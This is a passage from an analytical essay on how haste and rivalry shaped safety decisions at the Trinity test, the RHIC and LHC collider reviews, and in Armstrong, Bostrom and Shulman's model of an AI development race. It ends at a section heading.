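Fallout was a much newer worry. Scientists knew that an atomic explosion would create radioactive material, but they initially expected it to thin out harmlessly in the air over an isolated site. Planners realised "with some sense of urgency" that fallout might come down on towns only as the test drew closer, according to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a history published by the US Department of Energy.

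Their one experiment was a rehearsal on 7 May 1945, about nine hours after Germany surrendered. Workers stacked about 100 tons of TNT on a wooden tower, threaded it with tubes of dissolved radioactive material from a reactor, and blew it up. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98 percent of the radioactive material went up into the sky, far more than anyone had predicted. That was reassuring for people close by but less so for people downwind, particularly because the finest dust turned out to be the most radioactive.

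In June, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, two scientists at Los Alamos, warned in a memorandum of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation (National Security Archive, 2024). They estimated that a person in the area might receive about 22 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use) in the hours after the explosion. The official safety standard was 0.1 roentgens a day, and a few hundred at once can kill. They suggested covering the ground under the tower with crushed rock, concrete slurry and a film of oil to keep the dust down.

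Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed them. Hempelmann and his deputy, James Nolan, replied that serious harm in the towns was less likely than the memorandum implied, though they accepted that evacuation might be necessary. On 6 July Hirschfelder and Magee sent the test director another memorandum, which Carr lists as "Improbability of Danger from Active Material Falling From Cloud". It isn't clear whether they changed their emphasis because of better calculations or because of the cold reception.

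Nolan took the safety plan to Groves for approval. Years later, Nolan told the journalist Lansing Lamont that Groves had asked him whether he was a propagandist for Hearst, the newspaper publisher, and had seemed angry with him for raising the subject. An evacuation would attract reporters and endanger the project's secrecy. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, had to step in before Groves agreed. Groves was also afraid of lawsuits, and this seems to have persuaded him more than the medical argument did.

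On 27 June, less than three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer assured Groves that even on the most extreme assumptions no community would receive a serious dose of radiation. He thought nobody outside the area they controlled would "in fact be measurably exposed". Three days later, the organisers fixed the date of the test and named Oppenheimer's brother Frank chairman of a safety committee.

Despite this assurance, preparations for an evacuation continued. The Army assembled 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, tents, rations and 500 gallons of drinking water, enough to look after about 450 people for two days. Army intelligence agents mapped everyone they could find within 64 kilometres. Officials drafted a press release about an exploding ammunition dump that contained gas shells, so they could move people without telling them why. Joseph Hoffman, a physicist who led the monitors outside the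 test site, was the only person with authority to order an evacuation. His teams were to drive set routes in pairs and report by radio. He also had instructions to keep signed, handwritten notes, because he would be the chief witness if anyone sued.

The limits allowed high doses of radiation. On about 10 July Oppenheimer approved a recommendation to evacuate people if their total dose reached 60 to 100 roentgens, at least 600 times the daily standard. The doctors later set an upper limit of 75 roentgens over two weeks and, according to their notes, "raised" the safe limit for the peak rate to 15 roentgens an hour. The US Department of Energy today allows its workers about 5 roentgens a year.

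### What came down, and who was moved

The cloud split into three parts that drifted north, west and north-east. The top part dropped most of its radioactive material well beyond the test site, on a strip about 160 kilometres long and 50 kilometres wide. At 8:30 a.m., about 32 kilometres from the explosion, Magee measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon that the scientists soon renamed Hot Canyon. At 9:05 Hoffman recorded 15 roentgens an hour, exactly the limit, on the road east of the hamlet of Bingham.

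Meanwhile, communications broke down. The headquarters in Albuquerque failed to direct the monitors, and at Bingham a member of Hoffman's own team told some of them that they were wasting their time. Arthur Breslow's radio failed, so he drove through a valley full of radioactive dust to find another. He had forgotten his respirator and breathed through a slice of bread. When he reached a working radio near Bingham, he heard that the radiation count was rising fast and that people might have to be evacuated immediately. The readings then fell, and Hoffman decided not to evacuate anybody, on the grounds that the high readings came from uninhabited areas. He sent the soldiers home at 1 p.m.

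The only people who left their positions because of a radiation reading were project staff in the shelter north of the explosion. They fled when an instrument showed a sudden rise in radiation. The instrument was later found to have been improperly calibrated.

The day after the test, two of the doctors found the Ratliffs, a couple living with their young grandson, in a ranch house about 1.6 kilometres from Hot Canyon. The Army survey had missed them. The doctors decided not to evacuate the family for the time being, because the radiation had already fallen to a fairly low level. It had rained on the evening after the test, and Hempelmann noted that the rain had probably carried radioactive material into the family's drinking water. The staff took water samples but apparently did not tell the Ratliffs about a possible risk. Months later, Mr Ratliff said that for several days the ground and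 the fence posts had looked as if they were covered in frost.

Hempelmann calculated that the Ratliffs received 47 roentgens of gamma radiation in two weeks. The ordinary standard of 0.1 a day would have allowed 1.4. His figure was also about twice what Hirschfelder and Magee had predicted, although their prediction covered only the first hours. The dose was still below the limits set for the test, as was the initial rate of about 7 roentgens an hour at a ranch house that was probably the family's. The rules would not have required anyone to move the Ratliffs even if the Army had put them on its map.

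When Groves heard that the monitors were concerned about a family, he said there was nothing he could do and referred them to Warren. Warren reported on 21 July that the dust had been potentially a very serious hazard, and advised that any future test of this size be held where nobody lived within 240 kilometres. The next day he wrote "Boy what a narrow escape" in a private letter to Nolan, and said that many people would have died if they had fired in a steady wind, as originally planned.

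The clearest physical injuries were to animals. Radioactive dust burned the backs of cattle grazing north-east of the site, and the Army counted up to 600 with some damage. The government bought 75 of the worst affected. Hempelmann thought the Ratliffs were in excellent health during the following weeks, but he and his colleagues examined only a few families. Nobody monitored Ruidoso, where a girls' camp received significant fallout. Hempelmann said years later that a few people had probably received too much radiation, "but they couldn't prove it and we couldn't prove it".

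Researchers have since had trouble proving that the fallout harmed people. From 1948 a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed more than 2,900 square kilometres and found plutonium in the soil as far as 140 kilometres from the site. They saw no immediate danger to people outside the crater but would not rule out harm that took years to appear. In 2010 a study for the Centers for Disease Control found that exposure rates in public areas had reached 10,000 times the level now allowed. Its researchers could not say how many people had suffered harm, largely because nobody had measured how much radioactive material residents took in from air, food and drink.

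The National Cancer Institute tried to fill this gap in 2020. According to the National Security Archive's summary, its researchers attributed 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population to the fallout, compared with 0.3 percent of all cancers, and expected five counties to account for most of the extra cases. But Carr points out that they also concluded the uncertainty was too great for firm estimates. Congress passed a law in 1990 to compensate people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests, but did not extend it to those downwind of Trinity until 2025.

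### How far haste explains the difference

The test's organisers examined the risk of atmospheric ignition three years before the test, but they did not seriously address fallout until the last weeks. They then fitted the fallout precautions around a date they had chosen for another reason.

Atmospheric ignition and fallout were treated differently partly because the risks themselves differed. A few theorists could settle the ignition question on paper, and the answer didn't depend on the weather or the site. If it was reassuring, nobody had to do anything. Calculation couldn't remove the danger from fallout. Reducing it meant waiting for the right wind, treating the ground, moving people beforehand or finding an emptier site, and each of these took time or risked revealing the secret. Ignition would also have killed the people making the decision and everyone they knew, while fallout threatened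 a few hundred strangers.

The deadline clearly affected the decision to go ahead. Because of it, the organisers passed over two days with a better forecast and carried out the test between storms, when they might otherwise have put it off for a day. It also left only about a month between Hirschfelder and Magee's warning and the explosion.

But Potsdam can't explain why the warning came so late. The planners had been working on the test since March 1944, and two scientists were enough to identify the danger once they looked. The project's general hurry probably hindered the fallout work somewhat without making it impossible. In the summer of 1944 Los Alamos found that its simpler plutonium design would not work and had to reorganise itself around a much harder one, so the obvious worry was whether the bomb would explode at all. But the project had been in a hurry in 1942 too, and physicists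 still found time for the ignition question.

Secrecy explains how the project treated the people downwind better than urgency does. Planners could not ask ranchers to leave for a day, or to cover their water tanks, without giving them some idea of what was coming. The bombing of Hiroshima three weeks after the test ended the need to hide it, and the war was over within another ten days. When the doctors visited the Ratliffs, they still told them little. By then fear of lawsuits seems to have replaced wartime security as a reason for saying little, and urgency played no part.

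The planners also knew little about fallout, because nobody had ever seen it from an atomic explosion. Their monitoring plan covered radiation from outside the body but not dust that people might inhale or swallow. Warren's letter is the most striking evidence of this ignorance, because the planners had wanted the steady wind that he thought would have caused so many deaths. If he was right, waiting for what they considered good weather could have made things worse, and the mixed winds of 16 July may have helped to prevent those deaths. His judgement was hasty and private, and nobody seems to have checked it, but it is a reason not to assume that waiting two more days would have made the test safer.

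Ignorance does not fully excuse the organisers. They had a written warning that was roughly right, and they knew the ordinary limit of 0.1 roentgens a day when they chose to tolerate hundreds of times as much. Greater knowledge did not reliably lead to more caution later. In January 1951, when the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and the Korean War was under way, the United States began testing atomic bombs in Nevada, about 105 kilometres from Las Vegas, although Warren had asked for a distance of 240 kilometres.

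## 1999 to 2012: collider safety reviews and the race for the Higgs boson

In 1999 a letter to Scientific American revived the fear that an experiment might destroy the world. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start RHIC, a new collider that would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. The magazine's July issue printed the letter, which was about the danger of black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that Wilczek dismissed black holes and then, apparently as an afterthought, mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions might produce strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster implausible, but compared strangelets to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. On 18 July the Sunday Times in London ran the headline "Big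 Bang machine could destroy Earth".

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists from MIT, Yale and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. Engineers were already commissioning the machine when Marburger announced the group's conclusion on 6 October, less than three months after the headline. Three theorists at CERN had finished a separate study in September. RHIC began operating the next year.

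AI Impacts suspects that these studies appeared only because of the press attention. That seems right for strangelets but not for every danger. In 1983, when RHIC was only a proposal, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had worked out whether a collider could trigger the collapse of the vacuum. Marburger's four reviewers, Jaffe and colleagues, knew of no similar study for strangelets. Yet Brookhaven and CERN had already run heavy nuclei through older accelerators, at energies the four thought more likely to produce strangelets than RHIC's.

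### The cosmic-ray argument and the bounds of 1999

The reviews all rely to some degree on cosmic rays, fast nuclei from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many carry more energy than any accelerator can supply, so similar collisions have already happened naturally a vast number of times. If *N* natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance that a single collision causes one is unlikely to be much above 1/*N*, and a machine that makes *n* collisions carries a risk of at most about *n*/*N*. Hut and Rees counted about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions whose effects would have reached us by now. RHIC would make about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> in ten years, so Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of destroying the vacuum at no more than 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>. The argument's weak point is that a cosmic ray usually hits a target at rest, so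 whatever the collision creates moves at nearly the speed of light and may break up or escape before it does any harm. When two beams meet head-on, their products can be left almost at rest.

AI Impacts also points out that nobody would be here to notice if the vacuum had collapsed, so our existence may be weaker evidence for the vacuum bound than it looks. Evidence from distant stars is better in this respect, because people on Earth could see one explode.

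In the CERN study, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) first considered the Moon's survival. It could not rule out a risk of about one in a thousand over five years of running, even if they ignored the difference in speed between strangelets made on the Moon and those made in a collider. They therefore turned to natural collisions more like those in a collider, in which two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet head-on in space. A strangelet from such a collision would be slow enough to survive. It would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed a new star. The strangelet would then convert the star, causing it to explode much like a supernova.

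Let *p* be the chance that one gold collision at RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet. They calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10<sup>16</sup> × *p* of these strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if an unfamiliar kind had raised that number by half. This puts *p* below 10<sup>−19</sup>. RHIC would produce 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 in a billion per year and below 2 in 100 million over ten years. Kent later multiplied this ten-year figure by the world's population.

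Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument too. If strangelets fell apart after, say, a millionth of a second, they would never reach a star, but one made in a laboratory might last long enough to start a catastrophe. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more ways the bounds from nature could fail, though none weakened the theoretical case against strangelets.

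Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on that theoretical case. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to hold together for a while, and a collision would have to produce such a lump. The lump would also have to carry a negative charge, because nuclei are positive and would repel a positive lump. The four physicists considered each of these conditions unlikely, and a disaster would require all of them.

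Relying on theory has its own dangers, as Wilczek's dismissal of black holes illustrates. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Johnson notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind his dismissal. Jaffe and colleagues had calculated that gravity at RHIC would be at least 10<sup>22</sup> times too weak to matter. But if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be far stronger at very short distances. Cosmic rays would have been making the same black holes all along, so this doesn't mean that RHIC was dangerous, but an argument that looked conclusive in 1999 depended on an assumption that physicists soon had reason to question.

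### Kent's criticism

In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues also used the Moon's survival to bound the risk of catastrophe. On their most pessimistic assumptions, it ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 10,000, which they wrote still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a number. Jaffe and colleagues then removed the phrase, refined the calculation to get a bound of 1 in 100,000, and added that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Even that bound would allow up to 60,000 expected deaths.

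Kent later guessed how capable physicists had come to write the original sentence. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, then on the physicists' assumptions the Moon would have encountered about 10,000 dangerous strangelets in its lifetime, and its chance of surviving would have been *e*<sup>−10,000</sup>, practically zero. The Moon is still there, so a disaster at RHIC is clearly not almost certain. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have encountered one such strangelet on average, and its chance of surviving would have been *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 37 percent. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

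Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake, which Kent pointed out to them in January 2000. They wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the true risk equalled their bound, RHIC would cause an average of one disaster in that time, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent.

The correction did not reach the people who had made the decision. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the press that the argument had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

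Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anybody had an experiment to defend, and to do serious research well in advance on whether an experiment would meet them. He also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. Otherwise, he argued, the limit depends on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory chooses to consult. Apart from the limit Compton may have set in 1942, nobody seems to have named one beforehand. In February 2000, months after the Brookhaven report, staff there circulated a memo on an "asteroid test", by which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, which is about 1 in a billion a year. Kent rejected the test, arguing that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The timing is at least as troubling, because people who already know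 the result can easily choose a limit that it meets.

The CERN study did not meet Kent's standard of independence either. CERN was planning its own heavy-ion experiment, ALICE, so its theorists were judging a question their employer would soon face. However, CERN supported Kent financially while he wrote his critique.

Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN study, called Kent's multiplication "absurd". He had a point, since the true risk may be far below the bound. Kent accepted this, and said the risk is zero if current theory is correct. But anyone who offers the bound alone as reassurance has to be willing to run the experiment even if the risk is as high as the bound allows, and few people would knowingly kill 120 strangers for it.

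Kent's own limits are easier to dispute. He would tighten 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> if future generations count, and it is hard to see how observation alone could make anyone that confident about anything. He also conceded that basic research has a small chance of saving many lives, which might justify a looser limit. His criticism shows that the people who reassured the public had not thought carefully about what their numbers meant, not that RHIC was dangerous. There is no sign that a competitor was hurrying them, so scientists can evidently misjudge a global risk without a race.

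### CERN's reviews of 2003 and 2008

CERN's management had seen the trouble at Brookhaven and asked for a report on the LHC before similar questions came up. Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) produced a 14-page study, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, five years before start-up. CERN describes the group as independent in *Safety of the LHC*. Five of the six authors worked at institutions in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany, and the sixth at CERN. They concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. Their clearest numerical result was that even a magnetic monopole that could destroy protons would consume only about a microgram of matter before it left the Earth.

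By 2008 the LHC was nearly complete, public interest had revived, and physicists had published many new speculations about microscopic black holes. CERN's management commissioned an update from Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. It appeared in June, less than three months before the first protons circulated in the collider. Four of the five authors worked in CERN's theory division and the fifth at an institute in Moscow.

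They expressed their result as the number of times cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's collisions, rather than as a probability of disaster. A cosmic ray needs at least 10<sup>17</sup> electron volts of energy to match an LHC proton collision. More than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> such rays have hit the Earth since it formed, while about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions would occur in each of the two largest LHC detectors over its planned lifetime. By this count, cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about a hundred thousand times on Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10<sup>31</sup> times in the visible universe.

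By the *n*/*N* rule, the figure for the Earth excludes only risks above roughly 1 in 100,000, which is no better than the weakest bound for RHIC. Most of the evidence comes from stars, and it holds only if the difference in speed does not invalidate the comparison. Ellis and colleagues addressed this problem most thoroughly for black holes.

Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Physicists broadly agree on this, but no experiment has detected the radiation, so Ellis and colleagues also asked what would happen if black holes were stable. Most black holes produced by cosmic rays would have an electric charge. Electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth and the Sun, where billions would have collected without visible effect. Neutral ones could pass straight through the Earth, so for these the reviewers relied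 on Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), a study of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole.

How fast a black hole trapped inside the Earth would grow depends on how many dimensions space and time have. If there are seven or more, it would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years. If there are five or six, it could grow much faster, but such black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The Earth is safe in either case. This argument is much stronger than Wilczek's in 1999 because it still works if the theory that black holes evaporate is wrong.

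The best new evidence on strangelets came from RHIC. Its collisions behaved like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, and a strangelet would break up at some tens of billions. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. Strangelets should be even less likely at the LHC, because its collisions would be at least as hot and their protons and neutrons more thinly spread. This evidence is good, but physicists could collect it only because RHIC had turned out to be harmless. The reviewers also promised to check the furnace model with the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, which would take place after the go-ahead.

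The physics in the 2008 review was better than in the 1999 reports, but the review was less independent than the one from 2003. Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both the review and the black-hole study it relied on. The outside panel that examined the review for CERN's Scientific Policy Committee partly made up for this lack of independence. But none of the four groups of reviewers named a finding that would have led them to recommend delay.

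### Whether anyone could have postponed the start

Critics pressed Brookhaven to defer or cancel its experiments, but neither laboratory seems to have treated postponement as a real option. When Jaffe and colleagues wrote that they saw no reason to delay, they took the existing schedule for granted and asked whether anything justified departing from it, not how much more certain people could be after another six months. Kent thought further theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of trial runs, could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds a great deal. Opponents of the LHC sought a court injunction but did not get one.

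Even without a rival, both laboratories had strong reasons to keep to their plans. CERN had spent billions of Swiss francs on the LHC and had announced dates, and thousands of physicists were waiting for data. A long pause for safety would also have made the fears look more credible than the physicists believed they were. Kent warned against a mindset in which every interesting experiment must go ahead and every risk analysis is an exercise in justifying it. He thought this would eventually lead the public to lose trust in scientists.

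CERN could surely have survived a delay for a more independent safety review, because it survived a longer one after an accident in 2008. On 19 September, nine days after the first beam, one of the LHC's 10,000 high-current electrical joints failed. Escaping helium built up enough pressure to damage the connections between magnets, and soot and debris got into the beam pipes. The machine did not run again for fourteen months.

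### The Tevatron as a rival

While the LHC was out of action, the most powerful collider in the world was still Fermilab's Tevatron, its competitor in the search for the Higgs boson. The rivalry was older than the accident. In 2007 Fermilab's director, Pier Oddone, was already talking up his laboratory's chances, while John Ellis doubted that the Tevatron would see the particle, according to Physics Today's *Fermilab races to find the Higgs boson*. Ellis went on to become the first-named author of the LHC safety review the following year. In August 2008, a few weeks before the LHC's first beam, Fermilab announced that the Higgs probably did not have a mass of 170 GeV, as reported in Scientific American's *Fermilab says*. (A GeV is a billion electron volts, and a proton has a mass of about one.)

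The accident made Fermilab a serious contender to find the Higgs. Fermilab physicist Joe Lykken recalled in Lab Manager's *Doomsday Machine Suddenly Has American Rival* that "people laughed at the idea" because the Tevatron had not been built for that purpose. In February 2009 Oddone put Fermilab's chance of finding the Higgs at 50 percent in the worst case and 96 percent in the best, depending on the particle's mass, according to Softpedia's *The announcement has been made by US officials*. He expected hints of it to appear at Fermilab before they appeared at the LHC.

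Fermilab's odds were mostly for finding "evidence" of the Higgs, a signal that chance alone would produce about once in 700 tries, rather than for a discovery, where the figure is about once in 3.5 million. A chart in the particle physics magazine Symmetry (2009) also gave more modest odds than Oddone did, with a chance above 30 percent for most of the likely masses if the Tevatron ran through 2011. Fermilab was asking for funds to keep it running that long, so it had a reason to present the race as close.

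It was still a real race. The Tevatron's collision rate had risen sixfold in five years, and Jim Virdee, spokesman for one of the two big LHC experiments, thought the LHC might need until 2011 or 2012 to reach the required sensitivity. But many LHC physicists had trained at the Tevatron, physicists at the two machines would at first look for different signs of the Higgs, and Oddone described the search as a joint quest.

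The prize was mainly prestige. The physicist Sean Carroll wrote on his blog, Preposterous Universe, that the rest of the world cared more about finding the particle than about the race. Losing would have hurt CERN's standing, but the public would have learned the same physics. The rivalry also could not have justified accepting a risk to the world, because the Tevatron could not reach the LHC's energies, so nobody else would have run the same experiment if CERN had held back. In the terms used earlier for the bomb, *q* was close to zero.

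### Running through the winter

In December 2008 CERN's director general, Robert Aymar, said that the top priority was to give the experiments collision data "as soon as reasonably possible", according to CERN's *LHC to restart in 2009* (2008). In early February 2009 the accelerator specialists met in Chamonix, France, to decide how to do this.

CERN normally shuts down its accelerators in winter, when electricity costs about three times as much. In *Summary of Chamonix 09* (2009), Steve Myers, CERN's director for accelerators, calculated that a winter break would leave the LHC only 24 weeks of physics in 2009 and 2010. With the break, if repairs slipped by more than a month, the first results would have to wait until August or September 2010. CERN chose to run through the winter, which would add 20 weeks at an extra cost of about 8 million euros.

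The specialists found it harder to agree on how many repairs to finish before restarting. They wanted to fit the magnets with extra relief valves, which let helium escape before the pressure damages anything. One plan was to equip all eight sectors of the ring before the restart, which would limit the damage from any further accident in 2010, shorten the total time in shutdown and save electricity. The other was to equip four sectors in 2009 and the rest a year later, so that beams and physics could start sooner. Myers's slides record "No consensus in Chamonix". Management then chose the faster plan. The physicist JoAnne Hewett, who attended Myers's public summary, reported in *Chamonix Summary @ CERN* (2009) that the schedule had no slack and that work was already a week and a half behind.

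In its public announcement of 9 February, CERN (2009) described a consensus among all the technical specialists that the schedule was "tight but realistic". This doesn't strictly contradict Myers's slide, since people can agree that a timetable is feasible and still disagree about whether it is the best one. But anyone who read only the announcement would not have known that the specialists were divided over the valves. CERN did not mention the Tevatron, and said that running through to autumn 2010 would give the experiments enough data to carry out their first new analyses and announce results that year.

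The rivalry may have influenced the choice, but the evidence is thin. Oddone gave his odds about a week after CERN had made its decision, though CERN had long known that Fermilab was competing. Physicists had waited years for data and would have been impatient even without a rival. There was also a safety argument for the faster plan, because an early start in part of the ring would reveal other bad joints sooner. CERN also kept its most important protection, a new system for detecting overheating joints, which everybody at Chamonix agreed had to work around the whole ring before any collisions. Myers said the system would have prevented the September accident. The restart had just slipped by six weeks, partly so that engineers could install it.

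### Risk to the machine and risk to the world

The Chamonix dispute was about damage to magnets. Fewer relief valves could make another accident more expensive but could not make a black hole more likely, so the hurried restart is not evidence that competition led CERN to risk destroying the planet.

CERN judged the risk to its magnets in some ways more strictly than any of the four reviews judged the risk to the world. Its engineers scored each possible failure by multiplying its probability by its impact. Jaffe and colleagues had explicitly declined to weigh probability against severity in this way. *Risk Analysis for the Different Consolidation Proposals* (Strait, 2009) compared the repair plans before management chose between them. Myers also appointed a risk panel, and all but one of its members were not involved in the daily repair work, according to the panel's report to CERN. The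 engineers also defined a "Maximum Conceivable Incident". Nobody had calculated its probability, and most specialists thought it was close to zero, but CERN still planned to fit valves throughout the ring to limit the damage.

Part of the difference is reasonable. A joint had just failed, and engineers knew what a magnet costs and how many spares they had. No known mechanism for the catastrophes critics feared had survived close examination. But the laboratory could also have asked people outside its theory division to review whether the collider endangered the Earth, as it did when it appointed people outside the repair team to judge whether the magnets were safe.

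### Half energy and a longer run

The LHC's designers had intended each beam to reach 7 trillion electron volts (TeV). After Chamonix the plan was 5 TeV. In the summer of 2009, tests showed that some of the copper around the joints, which carries the current if a superconductor warms up, had too much resistance for full energy. In August CERN decided to start at 3.5 TeV. The new director general, Rolf Heuer, said in CERN's *LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run* (2009) that operators could gain experience safely while the experiments explored new territory. A CERN spokesman described the decision to Science News (2009) as a compromise between preventing further damage and reaching energies high enough for the physics.

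Higher energy makes Higgs bosons more common, so a laboratory that cared only about beating Fermilab would have pushed for more than half the LHC's design energy. CERN could be this cautious and still compete because the Tevatron's beams reached only about 1 TeV, so the LHC was far more powerful even at half energy.

In early 2010 CERN chose one long run followed by one long shutdown over several short shutdowns, each followed by a step up in energy. Myers (2010) explained that this would give engineers time to prepare the repairs properly. He added that 18 to 24 months of data would "firmly establish the LHC as the world's foremost facility" in its field. Of CERN's stated reasons, this comes closest to an admission that it was competing, though Myers did not name the Tevatron here either.

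The long shutdown was due to begin in December 2011 so that engineers could replace joints that might be faulty. Senior LHC physicists asked CERN to postpone it and to raise the energy to 4 TeV per beam, according to Physics World's *LHC will run at 7 TeV in 2012*. In January 2011 CERN agreed to run until the end of 2012 but refused the higher energy. In an interview, CERN Bulletin's *LHC to run in 2012* (2011), Heuer explained that the 2011 data might contain hints of the Higgs but not enough for a discovery, and that another year would provide the rest. Myers said in the same interview that the risk of the higher energy was too great for the expected gain in sensitivity. In this decision about magnets, he openly weighed danger against benefit, which none of the reviewers had done for the risk to the world. CERN raised the energy to 4 TeV per beam a year later, when it had more experience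 of the machine.

CERN extended the run and postponed repairs to the LHC because a discovery seemed close. Competition with the Tevatron is a poor explanation for the decision. Earlier that month, budget problems had ended a plan to keep the Tevatron running until 2014, as BBC News noted in *Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to run into 2012*. The Tevatron would close in September 2011, and unless it found the Higgs before then, only the LHC could continue the search.

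Competition can lower the quality of research, but there is no evidence that it affected the safety reviews in this way. CERN published its first review in 2003, long before the race was close, and its second before the accident that gave Fermilab a chance to find the Higgs boson first.

On 2 July 2012 Fermilab's physicists announced the final results from ten years of Tevatron data. The data showed strong signs of the Higgs but fell short of the standard for a discovery, Reuters reported in *US sees strongest evidence of Higgs*. CERN announced the discovery two days later.

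## 2013 to 2022: models of a technology race, and AI companies founded with a race in mind

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. They wanted to know how much safety the competitors would give up to finish first.

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a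 disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### How careful a leader can afford to be

Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If it concedes, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. So the runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

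*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or, rearranged, *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. This matches the paper's result.

If the lead is 0.2 and *e* = 1, any safety level above 0.2 would give the runner-up a reason to overtake, so the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With *e* = 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. The runner-up would then get 0.3 by overtaking and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by conceding, so it gains nothing by lowering its own safety. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.36 by conceding, so it would overtake.

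In this model, the runner-up never launches anything, so all the danger comes from the leader, who gives up safety to avoid being overtaken. A less hostile rival therefore makes the leader safer even if the lead stays the same.

### More rivals and more information

Adding teams usually shrinks the leader's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is then *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. When *μ* is high, the outcome depends mostly on capability, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

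They also compared three states of knowledge. Teams might know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

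The comparisons between the percentages are more useful than the percentages themselves, which aren't forecasts because nobody knows how to measure *μ* or *e* for a real race. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the other states. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks with safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader skimps on safety whenever a single rival is close. Both situations become rarer as *μ* rises, but the chance of a close rival falls more slowly than the chance that every team is weak.

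Armstrong and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that more information increases the danger. The last row of the table is an exception, and they acknowledge such cases later in the paper. If skill matters little and enmity is moderate, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

Adding teams can also lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. In the other two states of knowledge, more teams never make the race safer, so Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence. Most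 of them were surely too far behind to worry the leader, and in the model, once capabilities are public, only the runner-up's distance behind the leader matters.

### Adding luck, repeated tests and desperate laggards

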